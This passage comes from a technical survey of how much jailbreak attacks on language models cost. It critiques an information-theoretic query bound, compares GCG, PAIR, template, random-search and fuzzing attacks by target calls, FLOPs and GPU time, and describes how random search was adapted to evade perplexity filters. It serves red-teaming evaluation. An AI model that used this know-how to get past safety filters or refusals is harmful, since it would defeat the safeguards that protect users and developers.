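The 7 bits still take little compute to obtain, since one backward pass cuts the number of swaps to consider by a factor of 125. Searching 125 times as many swaps by testing alone would take 64,000 forward passes per step instead of 512. Extra tests also bring diminishing returns, because each doubling adds only one bit.

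Zou and colleagues also used GCG to find a single suffix for several requests. The program computes a gradient for each request, limits its length and adds the gradients together before making the shortlist. With ten requests it computes 6.4 million numbers, but the shortlist stays the same length and the limit on information is still 7 bits. The extra numbers make the shortlist suit all ten requests, but the number of bits doesn't measure this benefit.

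Bits also don't measure how much a swap lowers the loss. The best of 512 candidates might still make the prompt worse. The figure of 19.3 bits assumes that only one swap is good enough. If 1,000 of the 640,000 were good enough, the attacker would need only 9.3 bits to find one, which is one reason a rough signal can be enough for a search. Scarlett and Cevher make the same kind of adjustment for estimation problems where a near miss counts as a success.

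### Verdicts and replies

The information in a verdict depends on how likely the prompt is to succeed.

| Chance of success | Average information in the verdict | Information in a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.0014 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

At a 1% chance of success, most of the average information comes from the rare "yes", which carries 6.6 bits. But a "yes" ends the attack, so an attacker working on a single request can only use the "no" verdicts to guide the search, and these carry little information because the attacker already expected them.

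One GCG step can supply at most 16 bits, which is as much as about 200 verdicts at 0.08 bits each. The comparison is rough because the gradient and the loss tests help identify a swap that lowers the loss, while a verdict shows whether one particular prompt works.

In principle, yes-or-no answers can be very efficient. Scarlett and Cevher show that reliably identifying one of M possibilities takes roughly log₂ M answers, or about 19 for the 640,000 swaps. To get close to this, each question has to divide the remaining possibilities roughly in half, for example by asking whether the right token is in the first half of the vocabulary. But an attacker can only send a chatbot a prompt and see whether it works, which may rule out little more than that prompt.

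A written reply can carry much more information. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 could hold up to 449 bits, although real replies hold far less because they are so predictable. In the earlier example of the assistant that won't name colours, suppose it refuses outright 94% of the time and takes each of the other six stances 1% of the time. The stance alone then carries 0.48 bits on average, six times as much as a verdict on whether it complied. The wording can add more information, such as the hint about the rainbow.

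### Kaneko and Baldwin's law

In October 2025, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a formula that turns bits into a number of target calls. T is the property the attacker is after, such as whether a jailbreak succeeds. Z is everything the service shows after one call, and ε is the probability of failure that the attacker is willing to accept. The number of calls is then

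N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z; T)

If the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is 6.6. The formula then gives 66 calls for a signal that carries 0.1 bits per call, and 13 for one that carries 0.5 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin present this number as the minimum for any attack, and one that a well-designed attack can reach to within a constant factor.

They tested it on seven models: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4 (in fact the smaller GPT-4o mini), three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Besides jailbreaks, the experiments covered attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions and to recover articles that the researchers had made a model unlearn. The attacker saw one of four things:

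- the reply only
- the reply and its logits
- the reply and the model's visible reasoning
- the reply, the logits and the reasoning

Two adaptive attacks, based on GCG and PAIR, used this feedback to write the next prompt. A non-adaptive attack kept paraphrasing the original request without using the feedback. Each attack could make up to 2,000 calls. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful in any category. This test is lenient because it doesn't check whether the reply answers the request.

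The researchers estimated the mutual information by training a small network on top of RoBERTa, an older language model, to recognise which signals go with success. They used three training methods, each designed to give a lower bound on the true value, and used the highest estimate.

Attacks needed about a thousand calls with replies alone, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with visible reasoning. The researchers plotted the logarithm of the number of calls against the logarithm of the estimated information. If the number of calls is inversely proportional to the information, the points should lie on a line with a slope of −1.

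| Target model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Slope, non-adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | −1.01 | 0.26 |

Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that the data confirm their law. They describe the slopes as averages over all three tasks, although they say they used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 only for jailbreaks. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, suggests that a company can cap an attacker's best possible progress by limiting the number of calls multiplied by the bits per call.

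The adaptive slopes are very close to −1, but they only test whether the number of calls is inversely proportional to the information. They don't test the numerator, log₂(1/ε), and the argument for it has serious errors.

### Errors in the proof

The proof of the minimum relies on Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess an unknown from signals that carry a given amount of information. Scarlett and Cevher explain the inequality with two questions about a guess. The first is whether the guess is right. If the probability of a wrong guess is ε, the answer has an entropy of h(ε). The second question arises only when the guess is wrong, and asks which of the other possibilities is true. A yes-or-no target has only one other possibility, so the second question adds no entropy.

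The uncertainty left after the guess is therefore at most h(ε). If both answers were equally likely at the start, the uncertainty was 1 bit, so the signals must have supplied at least 1 − h(ε) bits. With at most I bits per call, this gives

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

Kaneko and Baldwin start from the same inequality. They observe that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that the signals must have supplied at least log₂(1/ε) bits. That doesn't follow, because a small remaining uncertainty means that the signals supplied nearly all of the original 1 bit, and they can't have supplied more than that.

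| Accepted error | Kaneko and Baldwin's minimum | Minimum from Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 / I | 0.53 / I |
| 1% | 6.6 / I | 0.92 / I |
| 0.01% | 13.3 / I | 1.00 / I |

The quick check described earlier, which is right 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits, is a counterexample to Kaneko and Baldwin's formula. If the attacker can repeat it on the same prompt with independent errors, a majority vote of five checks is wrong 0.86% of the time. For an error of 1%, however, the formula gives a minimum of 12.5 checks, while Fano's inequality gives 1.7. A perfect check carries 1 bit and settles the question in one use, but the formula still gives a minimum of 6.6 checks.

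The formula does hold for targets with very many possible values, such as a hidden text, but the minimum it gives is far too low. For 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely texts and a 1% error, the usual form of Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 98/I calls, while the formula gives 6.6/I. The number of calls then depends mainly on how much text the attacker has to recover and hardly at all on ε.

Adaptive calls complicate even the corrected bound. Scarlett and Cevher warn that two answers that were equally likely at the start may not remain so once earlier results have influenced the next question. The information per call calculated from the starting odds may therefore be wrong for later calls.

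To show that an attack can reach the minimum, Kaneko and Baldwin use the sequential probability ratio test, which collects evidence for and against a hypothesis until one side is far enough ahead. The speed of this process depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different the signals look in the two cases. If p₁ is the distribution of signals when the answer is yes and p₀ when it is no, the divergence is

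D(p₁ ‖ p₀) = Σ p₁(z) · log₂(p₁(z) / p₀(z))

To bring mutual information into the result, they state that for equally likely answers

I(Z; T) = ½ [D(p₁ ‖ p₀) + D(p₀ ‖ p₁)]

The two sides of this equation are equal only when the signal carries no information. For the check that is right 90% of the time, both divergences are 2.54 bits, so the right-hand side is also 2.54 bits. The mutual information is 0.53 bits, and for a yes-or-no question it can never exceed 1 bit. By an inequality in Scarlett and Cevher, mutual information is at most a quarter of the sum of the two divergences, so the right-hand side is always at least twice the mutual information.

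The error makes the formula overstate how long the test takes, because the divergence is always at least twice the mutual information in this setting. But the argument for a matching bound requires the two quantities to stay within a constant factor of each other, and they don't. For a check that is right 99.9% of the time, the divergence is about ten times the mutual information, and the ratio keeps growing as the check improves.

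*Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) treats mutual information and KL divergence separately. Its upper bound on the cost of identifying a hypothesis has two terms. The first is the initial uncertainty divided by an information rate, and the second is the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong answer divided by a KL divergence. Roughly, mutual information determines how fast one can narrow down the possibilities, and KL divergence how fast one can become confident in the answer. The logarithm in Kaneko and Baldwin's formula corresponds to the second term.

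### What logits can add

For jailbreaks, the definition of T causes a separate problem. Kaneko and Baldwin define the target as a function of the reply, such as a flag for success or failure. An attacker who has the reply and can run the judge therefore already knows T. No uncertainty remains, so the mutual information equals the whole entropy of T:

I(reply; T) = I(reply and logits; T) = H(T)

Logits and visible reasoning cannot add anything to this, yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that they raise the leakage by about 0.5 bits per call.

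The estimates could have risen for two reasons. First, the small network may have been unable to predict from the text alone whether the moderation classifier would flag it, and extra inputs may have helped. In that case, the estimate measures how well one network can predict success, which is less than the information in the reply. Second, attacks with more feedback may have sent better prompts. If the chance of success per call rose from 1% towards 50%, the entropy of the verdict would also rise, even if the logits added no information about a given reply.

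MBZUAI describes the estimates as conservative approximations. A low estimate is cautious as a measure of how much a service leaks. But the formula divides by the estimate, so a low value makes the calculated minimum number of calls too high, and a company that relied on it would overestimate its protection.

### Finding a prompt or guessing a secret

The proof treats T as a fixed unknown that the attacker gradually learns. MBZUAI gives the question "will this prompt succeed?" as an example of T, but in a jailbreak attack the prompt changes with every call, and the answer changes with it. The attacker also needs to find a prompt that succeeds, not just predict the answer. If prompts succeed 1% of the time, an attacker who always predicts failure is right 99% of the time without making any calls or finding a jailbreak.

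Counting bits works well when there is a fixed secret. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) studies an attack on an encryption scheme that allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The secret key is a long list of numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, and the attacker learns only whether the system accepts or rejects each query. One query reveals whether a number is zero, and if it isn't, a second reveals its sign. If all three values are equally likely, each number has an entropy of 1.58 bits, and the attack uses 1.67 queries per number on average. Since each answer gives at most one bit, no attack of this kind could average fewer than 1.58 queries per number.

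Personal data stored by an AI agent is another fixed secret. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar analysis to attacks that extract such data. An unknown nine-digit number has an entropy of up to 30 bits. Recovering it reliably would take at least 30 yes-or-no answers, but a single written reply can contain the whole number. The paper's attack can often narrow the secret to a few candidates with one query.

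A jailbreak attacker has no particular prompt to discover. Many prompts may work, and the attacker needs only one. They can even find it without learning anything along the way. If each independent try succeeds with probability θ, the number of tries needed to reduce the chance of failure to ε is

N = log₂(1/ε) / log₂(1/(1 − θ))

This formula resembles Kaneko and Baldwin's, but here the attacker uses feedback only to know when to stop. The denominator is the information in a single "no", whereas theirs is the mutual information. At a 5% chance of success per try, the attacker needs 90 tries to reduce the chance of failure to 1%. At a 90% chance, two tries are enough, but the verdict carries 0.47 bits, so Kaneko and Baldwin's formula would give a minimum of more than 14 tries.

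For the same reason, limiting the total bits an attacker can receive (calls multiplied by bits per call) doesn't guarantee safety. An attacker may start with a prompt that already works on most requests, such as the template that Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote for GPT-4o. Most of the information used to write that template came from the researchers' earlier work, which a limit on further calls doesn't affect.

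### How the experiment ran GCG

None of the four settings gave the attacker gradients, even though one of the attacks was called GCG. In Kaneko and Baldwin's version, the program moves along the suffix from left to right. At each position, it tries every candidate token, without using a gradient to shortlist them, and keeps the one that most increases the likelihood of words that signal agreement relative to words that signal refusal. Because the attack needs no gradients, the researchers could run it on closed models, but this makes it a search with token probabilities, closer to the random search described earlier than to the original GCG.

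The program read the likelihoods directly when the service returned logits, and otherwise estimated them by sampling replies. This difference alone could explain much of the saving from logits. In the earlier limerick example, one change raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.02 to 0.021. An attacker with log-probabilities can see this increase after one call per prompt, while one who has to count replies needs about 20,000 samples just to bring the standard error of one estimate down to the size of the increase.

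The limit of 2,000 calls is too low to test every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary at even one position. Either the list of candidate tokens was much shorter than the vocabulary, or the researchers counted calls in some other way. They don't say which, so it is hard to compare their thousand calls with the call limits of other attacks.

The PAIR version is closer to the original. It gives the attacker model the text of the refusal and any visible reasoning, plus the average of the logits over the sentence if logits are available. A language model may have difficulty using this average, but the results for PAIR and the GCG version don't differ clearly enough to tell.

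### The empirical finding

The law has no valid proof, but the differences in the number of calls were measured in experiments and don't depend on it. Adaptive attacks needed far fewer calls when they had access to more than the reply, and this held across models from several developers. The size of the reduction is less certain. Kaneko and Baldwin say in their results that showing both logits and reasoning reduces the number of calls by roughly a factor of ten, but in their conclusion they give a factor of ten to a hundred.

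For GPT-4 and the OLMo models, the visible reasoning also wasn't something the service would otherwise have hidden, because the researchers obtained it by asking the model to think step by step. This request changes the prompt as well as the feedback, and reasoning aloud may itself make a model easier or harder to jailbreak. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about hiding reasoning than about hiding logits.

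The inverse relation between calls and bits may partly reflect how often prompts succeed. If each call has a 0.1%, 1% or 10% chance of success, an attacker who ignores all feedback needs an average of 1,000, 100 or 10 calls, respectively, and the entropy of the verdict is 0.011, 0.08 or 0.47 bits. Plotted on logarithmic scales, these points have a slope of about −1.2. A steep inverse relation can therefore arise even if the attacker learns nothing from the signal, although this isn't exactly the slope that Kaneko and Baldwin found.

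Varying the randomness of the target model's replies produced a similar pattern. Less random replies carried less estimated information, and attacks needed more calls. Success rates could explain this too. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, making its replies much less random will make it refuse almost every time, so repeated attempts are less likely to succeed by luck.

The flat slopes of the paraphrasing attack don't rule out this explanation. That attack ignores logits, so showing them can't change the number of calls it needs, and the plot shows the same number of calls at different amounts of estimated information. Besides its use of feedback, the attack also differs from the adaptive attacks in that the target model writes the paraphrases. A test with scrambled feedback, as suggested earlier for PAIR, would isolate the effect of a signal on the next prompt.

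## What each signal costs to use

Getting feedback takes target calls, computation, time and money, and attacks can rank differently depending on which of these a researcher counts. GCG can run for hours on the attacker's own hardware without sending prompts to anyone else's model. An attack that uses replies from a company's model may need little computation, but it leaves refused prompts in the company's logs.

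| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Replies from the target model | The attacker's own computation |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic in every model the attack runs | The risk of detection, and people's work |
| GPU time | Hours on a particular graphics processor (GPU) | Differences in hardware and software |
| Money | Fees for model services, or rent for hardware | Work done before the attack, such as writing templates |

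### The computation in one step

Each parameter of a language model takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass over L tokens through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2NL FLOPs, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) uses this approximation to estimate the compute for one step of GCG, PAIR and JailBroken. JailBroken puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates, chosen at random.

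template step = 2 · N(target) · L(reply) + 2 · N(judge) · L(judge input)

PAIR step = template step + 2 · N(attacker) · L(attacker text)

GCG step = (128 + 3) · 2 · N(target) · L(prompt) + template step

In the GCG formula, 128 is the number of candidates the program tests. The 3 represents the backward pass, which takes as much compute as two forward passes, plus an allowance of 50% for computing a gradient over a whole vocabulary. GCG also generates a reply and gets a verdict at every step, but only to check whether it can stop.

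For a target with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, including the suffix, one forward pass takes 2 × 7 billion × 100 FLOPs, or 1.4 TFLOPs. The 131 passes in the formula take 183 TFLOPs. A reply of 250 tokens adds only 3.5 TFLOPs.

The gradient accounts for 4.2 of the 183 TFLOPs, so it takes little more compute than one reply. GCG uses so much compute because it tests 128 candidates after computing each gradient. Running time isn't exactly proportional to FLOPs, though. Ciosek and colleagues' version of GCG ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast once they replaced the backward pass with a prediction, a much bigger speedup than the FLOP counts suggest.

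At 183 TFLOPs per step, a 500-step run uses about 92,000 TFLOPs, and testing 512 candidates per step would roughly quadruple that. In the comparison of 33 attacks described earlier, each method had 10¹⁷ FLOPs, enough for about 545 of the 183-TFLOP steps.

The formulas give a slight advantage to attacks with long prompts because, for templates and PAIR, they count the tokens that the target writes but not the ones it reads. Reading a 500-token template would take a 7-billion-parameter model 7 TFLOPs, twice as much as writing the reply.

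### The computation needed to reach 50% success

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the three attacks on nine open models, using 200 HarmBench requests and ten random seeds. Each attack stopped at its first success or after ten steps, and Llama 3.1 8B judged every reply. For each step limit, they plotted the attack's success rate against the average computation per request. They then read off the average computation at which an attack had succeeded on half the requests.

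The table gives this figure in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. Tulu 3 is a series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with a version available from each stage of training.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
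| Tulu 3, before fine-tuning | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, trained on example replies | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, then trained on preferences | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, then trained on checkable tasks | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

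On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR needed about a tenth of GCG's computation to succeed on half the requests, and templates needed even less. The computation per successful request was about 800 TFLOPs for GCG, 78 for PAIR and 46 for templates. Averaged over all requests, including those on which the attack failed, these figures are half as large.

The Tulu 3 results show that later training can reduce the computation needed to attack a model. The version trained only on example replies was the most robust of the fine-tuned models. After two further training stages, template attacks needed half as much computation and succeeded on 90% of requests, up from 50%.

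The researchers repeated the experiment with the 100 requests in another standard set, JailbreakBench, and got similar figures. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed 482 TFLOPs, PAIR 48 and templates 23. Some JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench, so this is only partly an independent check.

The computation needed also varied with the subject of the request. On Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, templates took about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on harassment as on cybercrime.

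Ehghaghi and colleagues' second measure is average efficiency, which they describe as the success gained per FLOP. Their formula divides the area under the curve by the total computation, which gives an average success rate, but the units in their results imply that they divided by computation again. By this measure, templates were about 18 times as efficient as GCG on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why GCG's cost rose so steeply with model size

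From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the computation needed for 50% success rose by a factor of 20 for GCG but only 2.8 for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against GCG but hardly at all against templates. Checking this requires separating the number of steps from the computation per step, which depends on the judge.

The paper gives the judge's input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, but this length may be in characters. At 2,000 tokens, one verdict from an 8-billion-parameter judge would take 32 TFLOPs. Templates reached 50% success on Qwen2.5-0.5B with only 8.2 TFLOPs in total, which must include at least one verdict. The program also cut each prompt to 1,000 characters and each reply to 1,500 before judging. Two thousand characters of English make roughly 500 tokens, so a verdict would take about 8 TFLOPs, which fits within the 8.2 total.

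With 8 TFLOPs per verdict, a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 250, the steps cost the following.

| Attack and target | Cost of one step | Computation at 50% success | Equivalent number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 0.5B | 21 TFLOPs | 20 TFLOPs | 0.9 |
| GCG, 7B | 195 TFLOPs | 400 TFLOPs | 2.1 |
| Templates, 0.5B | 8.3 TFLOPs | 8.2 TFLOPs | 1.0 |
| Templates, 7B | 11.5 TFLOPs | 23 TFLOPs | 2.0 |

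Both attacks needed about twice as many steps on the larger model. GCG's total compute rose 20-fold because each step also took nine times as much compute. The template attack's total rose only 2.8-fold because each step took 1.4 times as much, most of it for the judge, which stayed the same size. The difference between the two increases therefore comes mostly from the compute per step and is weak evidence of how well the larger model resists either attack. The success rates after ten steps are better evidence, and they fell from 99% to 73% for GCG and from 99% to 94% for templates.

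This reconstruction doesn't fit every result. GCG reached 50% success on the original Tulu 3 model with 59 TFLOPs, although by the formula, a single step on a model of that size takes over 200. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the compute needed for a verdict is too small to explain the gap between GCG and the other two attacks.

### Ten steps are few for GCG

Researchers normally run GCG for hundreds of steps. In this experiment, the suffix started as 20 exclamation marks, and each step could change one of them. GCG took an average of two steps to reach 50% success on Qwen2.5-7B, which left at least 18 of the exclamation marks in place. Many of these successes probably came from requests that needed almost no change for the model to answer them, so the experiment is weak evidence of what GCG can do or how much compute a full run takes.

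The short runs also affect the most surprising result. Safety training on Qwen3-4B lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks written in ordinary language, so it didn't protect the model against GCG's odd strings. But PAIR also begins by sending the plain request, and at low budgets it too succeeded more often against the safety-trained model than against the original. A simpler explanation is that the safety-trained model more often gave answers the judge labeled unsafe to plain requests, regardless of any text added after them.

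PAIR's measured cost per jailbreak is low partly because the judge saw the rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In one example from the paper, PAIR starts by asking how to pirate files without getting caught. By the tenth step, it asks how to share open-source software, and the judge counts the model's harmless guide as a jailbreak. TAP's off-topic check is meant to remove such prompts. Nobody has counted how many of PAIR's successes here were of this kind, so its true cost per jailbreak is higher by an unknown amount.

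Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could save computation by running GCG on a substitute model and sending the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B. Success rose quickly at first, but more steps on the substitute didn't raise it above 15% on HarmBench or 6% on JailbreakBench.

How much computation this saves depends on the substitute model. The paper names a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters in its description of the experiment, but Qwen2.5-0.5B in its results. With the Qwen model, the 131 passes in a GCG step would take about 13 TFLOPs instead of 210. The attacker would save nothing with the Tulu model, because it is as big as the target.

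### Longer runs give a different ranking

An earlier comparison, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024), let the attacks run much longer and found that GCG did better than PAIR. It tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests and counted the FLOPs of every model an attack used. Each attack kept its usual stopping rule except BEAST, which received more computation than its normal one-minute limit allows.

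| Attack | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Random search with loss values | 89% |
| GCG | 28% |
| AutoDAN | 22% |
| PAIR | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% |

The two studies cover very different amounts of computation. Boreiko and colleagues' random search against Llama-2-7B used a median of 34,200 TFLOPs per request, about 85 times what GCG needed for 50% success on Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR gets many of its successes within a few prompts, while GCG improves a suffix one token at a time and benefits from a longer run.

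Other differences also worked against PAIR. Boreiko and colleagues gave every target the safety instructions written for Llama 2, and their judge compared each reply with the original request, so an attack that drifted to a harmless topic didn't count as a success. The two studies therefore don't show how much of the reversal comes from the length of the runs.

The FLOP count for random search leaves out the work that went into its handwritten template and prepared suffixes. Boreiko and colleagues note that, by this measure, looking up a finished jailbreak in a list would count as zero FLOPs. They argue that ready-made prompts soon lose their value because developers patch them, but an attacker can still use one until that happens.

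Boreiko and colleagues also measured how a defence changes the resources an attack needs. They tested filters that reject prompts containing improbable sequences of words, and adapted random search to get past them. One filter looks up how common each pair of tokens is, and another runs a language model over the prompt.

| Defence on Llama-2-7B | ASR | Median TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90% | 34,200 |
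| Filter using token pairs | 62% | 51,700 |
| Filter using a language model | 62% | 234,000 |

Both filters lowered the success rate equally, but the attack needed 4.5 times as much computation against the second as against the first. A tester with a fixed amount of computation could run out and conclude that the second was safer. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of security. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks require more computation can protect a model as well as making them fail. That argument works for a cipher that would take centuries to break, but it is much less convincing when the extra computation takes a few hours on one GPU.

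### Fitting a curve to success and computation

A curve can describe both how fast an attack succeeds and how far it gets. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four types of attack on a shared scale of FLOPs, using several model families and sizes:

- optimisation of the prompt's tokens, as in GCG
- rewriting by a language model, as in PAIR
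- sampling many prompts and selecting among them
- genetic algorithms

They fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's success score. A simple curve of this kind is

S(C) = S_max · (1 − e^(−C / C₀))

where C is the computation, S_max is the level at which the score flattens out, and C₀ sets how quickly it gets there. Take two imaginary attacks. A rewriting attack has a ceiling of 80% and a C₀ of 100 TFLOPs, while a token-swapping attack has a ceiling of 95% and a C₀ of 1,000.

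| Computation | Rewriting attack | Token-swapping attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 TFLOPs | 51% | 9% |
| 1,000 TFLOPs | 80% | 60% |
| 3,000 TFLOPs | 80% | 90% |

The second attack overtakes the first at about 1,850 TFLOPs. A study that stopped at 1,000 TFLOPs and one that started at 3,000 would therefore rank them in opposite orders, each correctly for the range it covered.

A fitted ceiling may still be misleading. Feng and colleagues found that, under repeated sampling, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks as a power of the number of tries. This decline is much slower than an exponential one, but it means the success rate has no ceiling below 100%. A saturating curve fitted to a short run could level off while the true success rate is still slowly rising, and so underestimate what an attacker would achieve with more tries.

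Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran found that attacks based on rewriting tended to use computation most efficiently. These attacks also produced more natural-looking prompts. Across the attacks, misinformation was usually easier to elicit than other kinds of harmful content.

One possible reason for the efficiency is that rewriting starts from a better prompt. A plain request in good English may already be closer to working than the same request followed by a random suffix. The researchers also compared the updates themselves, treating rewriting as a form of optimisation and starting both methods from the same state, and found that rewriting improved the prompts more effectively than gradient updates did. In the limerick example, both methods would receive the same failed prompt. GCG would swap one token, the attacker model would write a new version, and the researchers would compare how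 much each change improved the prompt.

A better starting point therefore can't explain the whole advantage of rewriting, but the two methods also differ in how much they change the prompt at each step. GCG can change only one token, while a rewrite can change every word and turn a bare demand into a story. The advantage could come from these larger changes, from the attacker model's language training, or from the information in the reply.

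### The case for counting target calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue that FLOPs are the wrong basis for comparing black-box attacks. They give three reasons for counting target calls:

- Every black-box attack has to call the target, but only some use an attacker model, a judge or gradients.
- Companies limit the number of calls, and repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account.
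- Anyone can count calls, while the FLOPs of a closed model are generally unknown because its developer doesn't publish the details needed to compute them.

They also object to adding up all computation in one total, because attacks that use the same number of FLOPs can differ greatly in how exposed they are to the target's developer. By the earlier estimates, the 195 TFLOPs of one GCG step on a 7-billion-parameter model would be enough for about 17 template attempts, which would need 17 replies compared with one for the GCG step.

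He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models, with up to 100 target calls per HarmBench request. They count every reply from the target as a call, including refusals, blocked replies and replies to practice attempts before the main attack. If an attack asks for several replies at once, each one counts. They record calls to the attacker model separately. The table gives averages over the five models for some of the attacks, with a failed request counted as 100 calls.

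| Attack | ASR within 100 calls | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in a scenario | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| Random changes to characters | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 |

Eight fixed templates that disguise the request as code succeeded on 90.7% of requests without any search. The attack that makes random changes also beat PAIR and TAP, although it uses replies only to determine when to stop. PAIR and TAP used a fairly small attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might have made better use of the replies.

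The better method depended on the number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random changes. By 100 calls, random changes had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. TAP is the better choice for an attacker who expects to lose the account after a few refusals, but one who can make 100 calls could do slightly better with random changes, which don't require an attacker model.

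AutoDAN-Turbo's results suggest that a target model can make its replies less useful to an attacker. The attack chooses each new strategy based on the target's last reply. It succeeded on about 90% of requests against two Llama models, but on only 38.5% and 16.0% against the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI's open-weight series. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models' refusals are so uniform that the attack can learn little from them.

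Saving target calls can require more calls to the attacker model. ReNeLLM checks whether each rewritten prompt still looks harmful before sending it to the target, and rewrites it again if it doesn't. In a separate test with a limit of 20 target calls, ReNeLLM averaged 18.7 attacker calls per request and TAP averaged 49.6. If each attacker call involves 1,000 tokens, 50 calls to a 7-billion-parameter model take about 700 TFLOPs, which is more than three GCG steps take.

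The extra work doesn't always help. He et al. tested their own rewriting attack with and without ReNeLLM's check. Removing the check cut the average number of attacker calls from 19.0 to 7.0, and the success rate rose slightly, from 77.6% to 81.0%.

Counting target calls also leaves out the length of the text, the price of a call and the work of writing templates, as He et al. note. The count is even less suitable for gradient attacks. GCG computes a loss for each of its 128 candidates without generating a reply, so by these rules a full step would count as one call at most. An attack that runs entirely on a substitute model and then sends one prompt to the target would also count as one call, however long the search took. He et al. avoid this problem by comparing only black-box attacks. A comparison that includes gradient attacks needs to report both target calls and FLOPs.

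### GPU time

Ehghaghi and colleagues report that, on a single GPU, attacking one model with 200 requests of up to ten steps each took 3 to 10 hours with GCG and half an hour to an hour with PAIR or templates. That is about 1 to 3 minutes per request for GCG and 9 to 18 seconds for the others.

Full gradient searches take longer. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports about 10 minutes per prompt for GCG and about 3 for its own attack, not counting some preparation. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (2026) reports results for AttnGCG, the version of GCG that rewards attention to the suffix. Running it for 500 steps per request on Llama 3.1 8B took 21 minutes per request, or 2.6 seconds per step, and up to 42 gigabytes of GPU memory.

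They compared it with two fuzzers that see only replies. GPTFuzzer starts from handwritten templates, and PAPILLON starts without any.

| Attack | Successes out of 18 | Total time | Target calls | Fees for the helper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGCG | 1 | 6 h 26 min | Not reported | None |
| GPTFuzzer | 15 | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | $2.70 |

To compare attacks that succeed at different rates, *TRACE* (2026) divides the average cost per request by the success rate:

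cost per success = average cost per request / ASR

By this formula, GPTFuzzer took 13 minutes per success, PAPILLON 87 minutes and AttnGCG more than six hours. GPTFuzzer was faster partly because it tried each new template on all 18 requests, which spread out the time spent writing the template. PAPILLON wrote a new template for each request.

Martignago and colleagues gave each attack 500 iterations per request, but the final scoring favored GPTFuzzer, which could succeed with any of its templates, while AttnGCG had only one finished suffix to test. AttnGCG's time per success is also based on a single jailbreak in 18 requests. The time per request is therefore more reliable than the time per success.

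The formula can also favour an attack that works only on easy requests. An attack that costs $1 per request and succeeds on 20% of them costs $5 per success, while one that costs $9 per request and succeeds on 90% costs $10 per success. The first costs less per success, but spending more on it may never get the harder requests answered.

### Money

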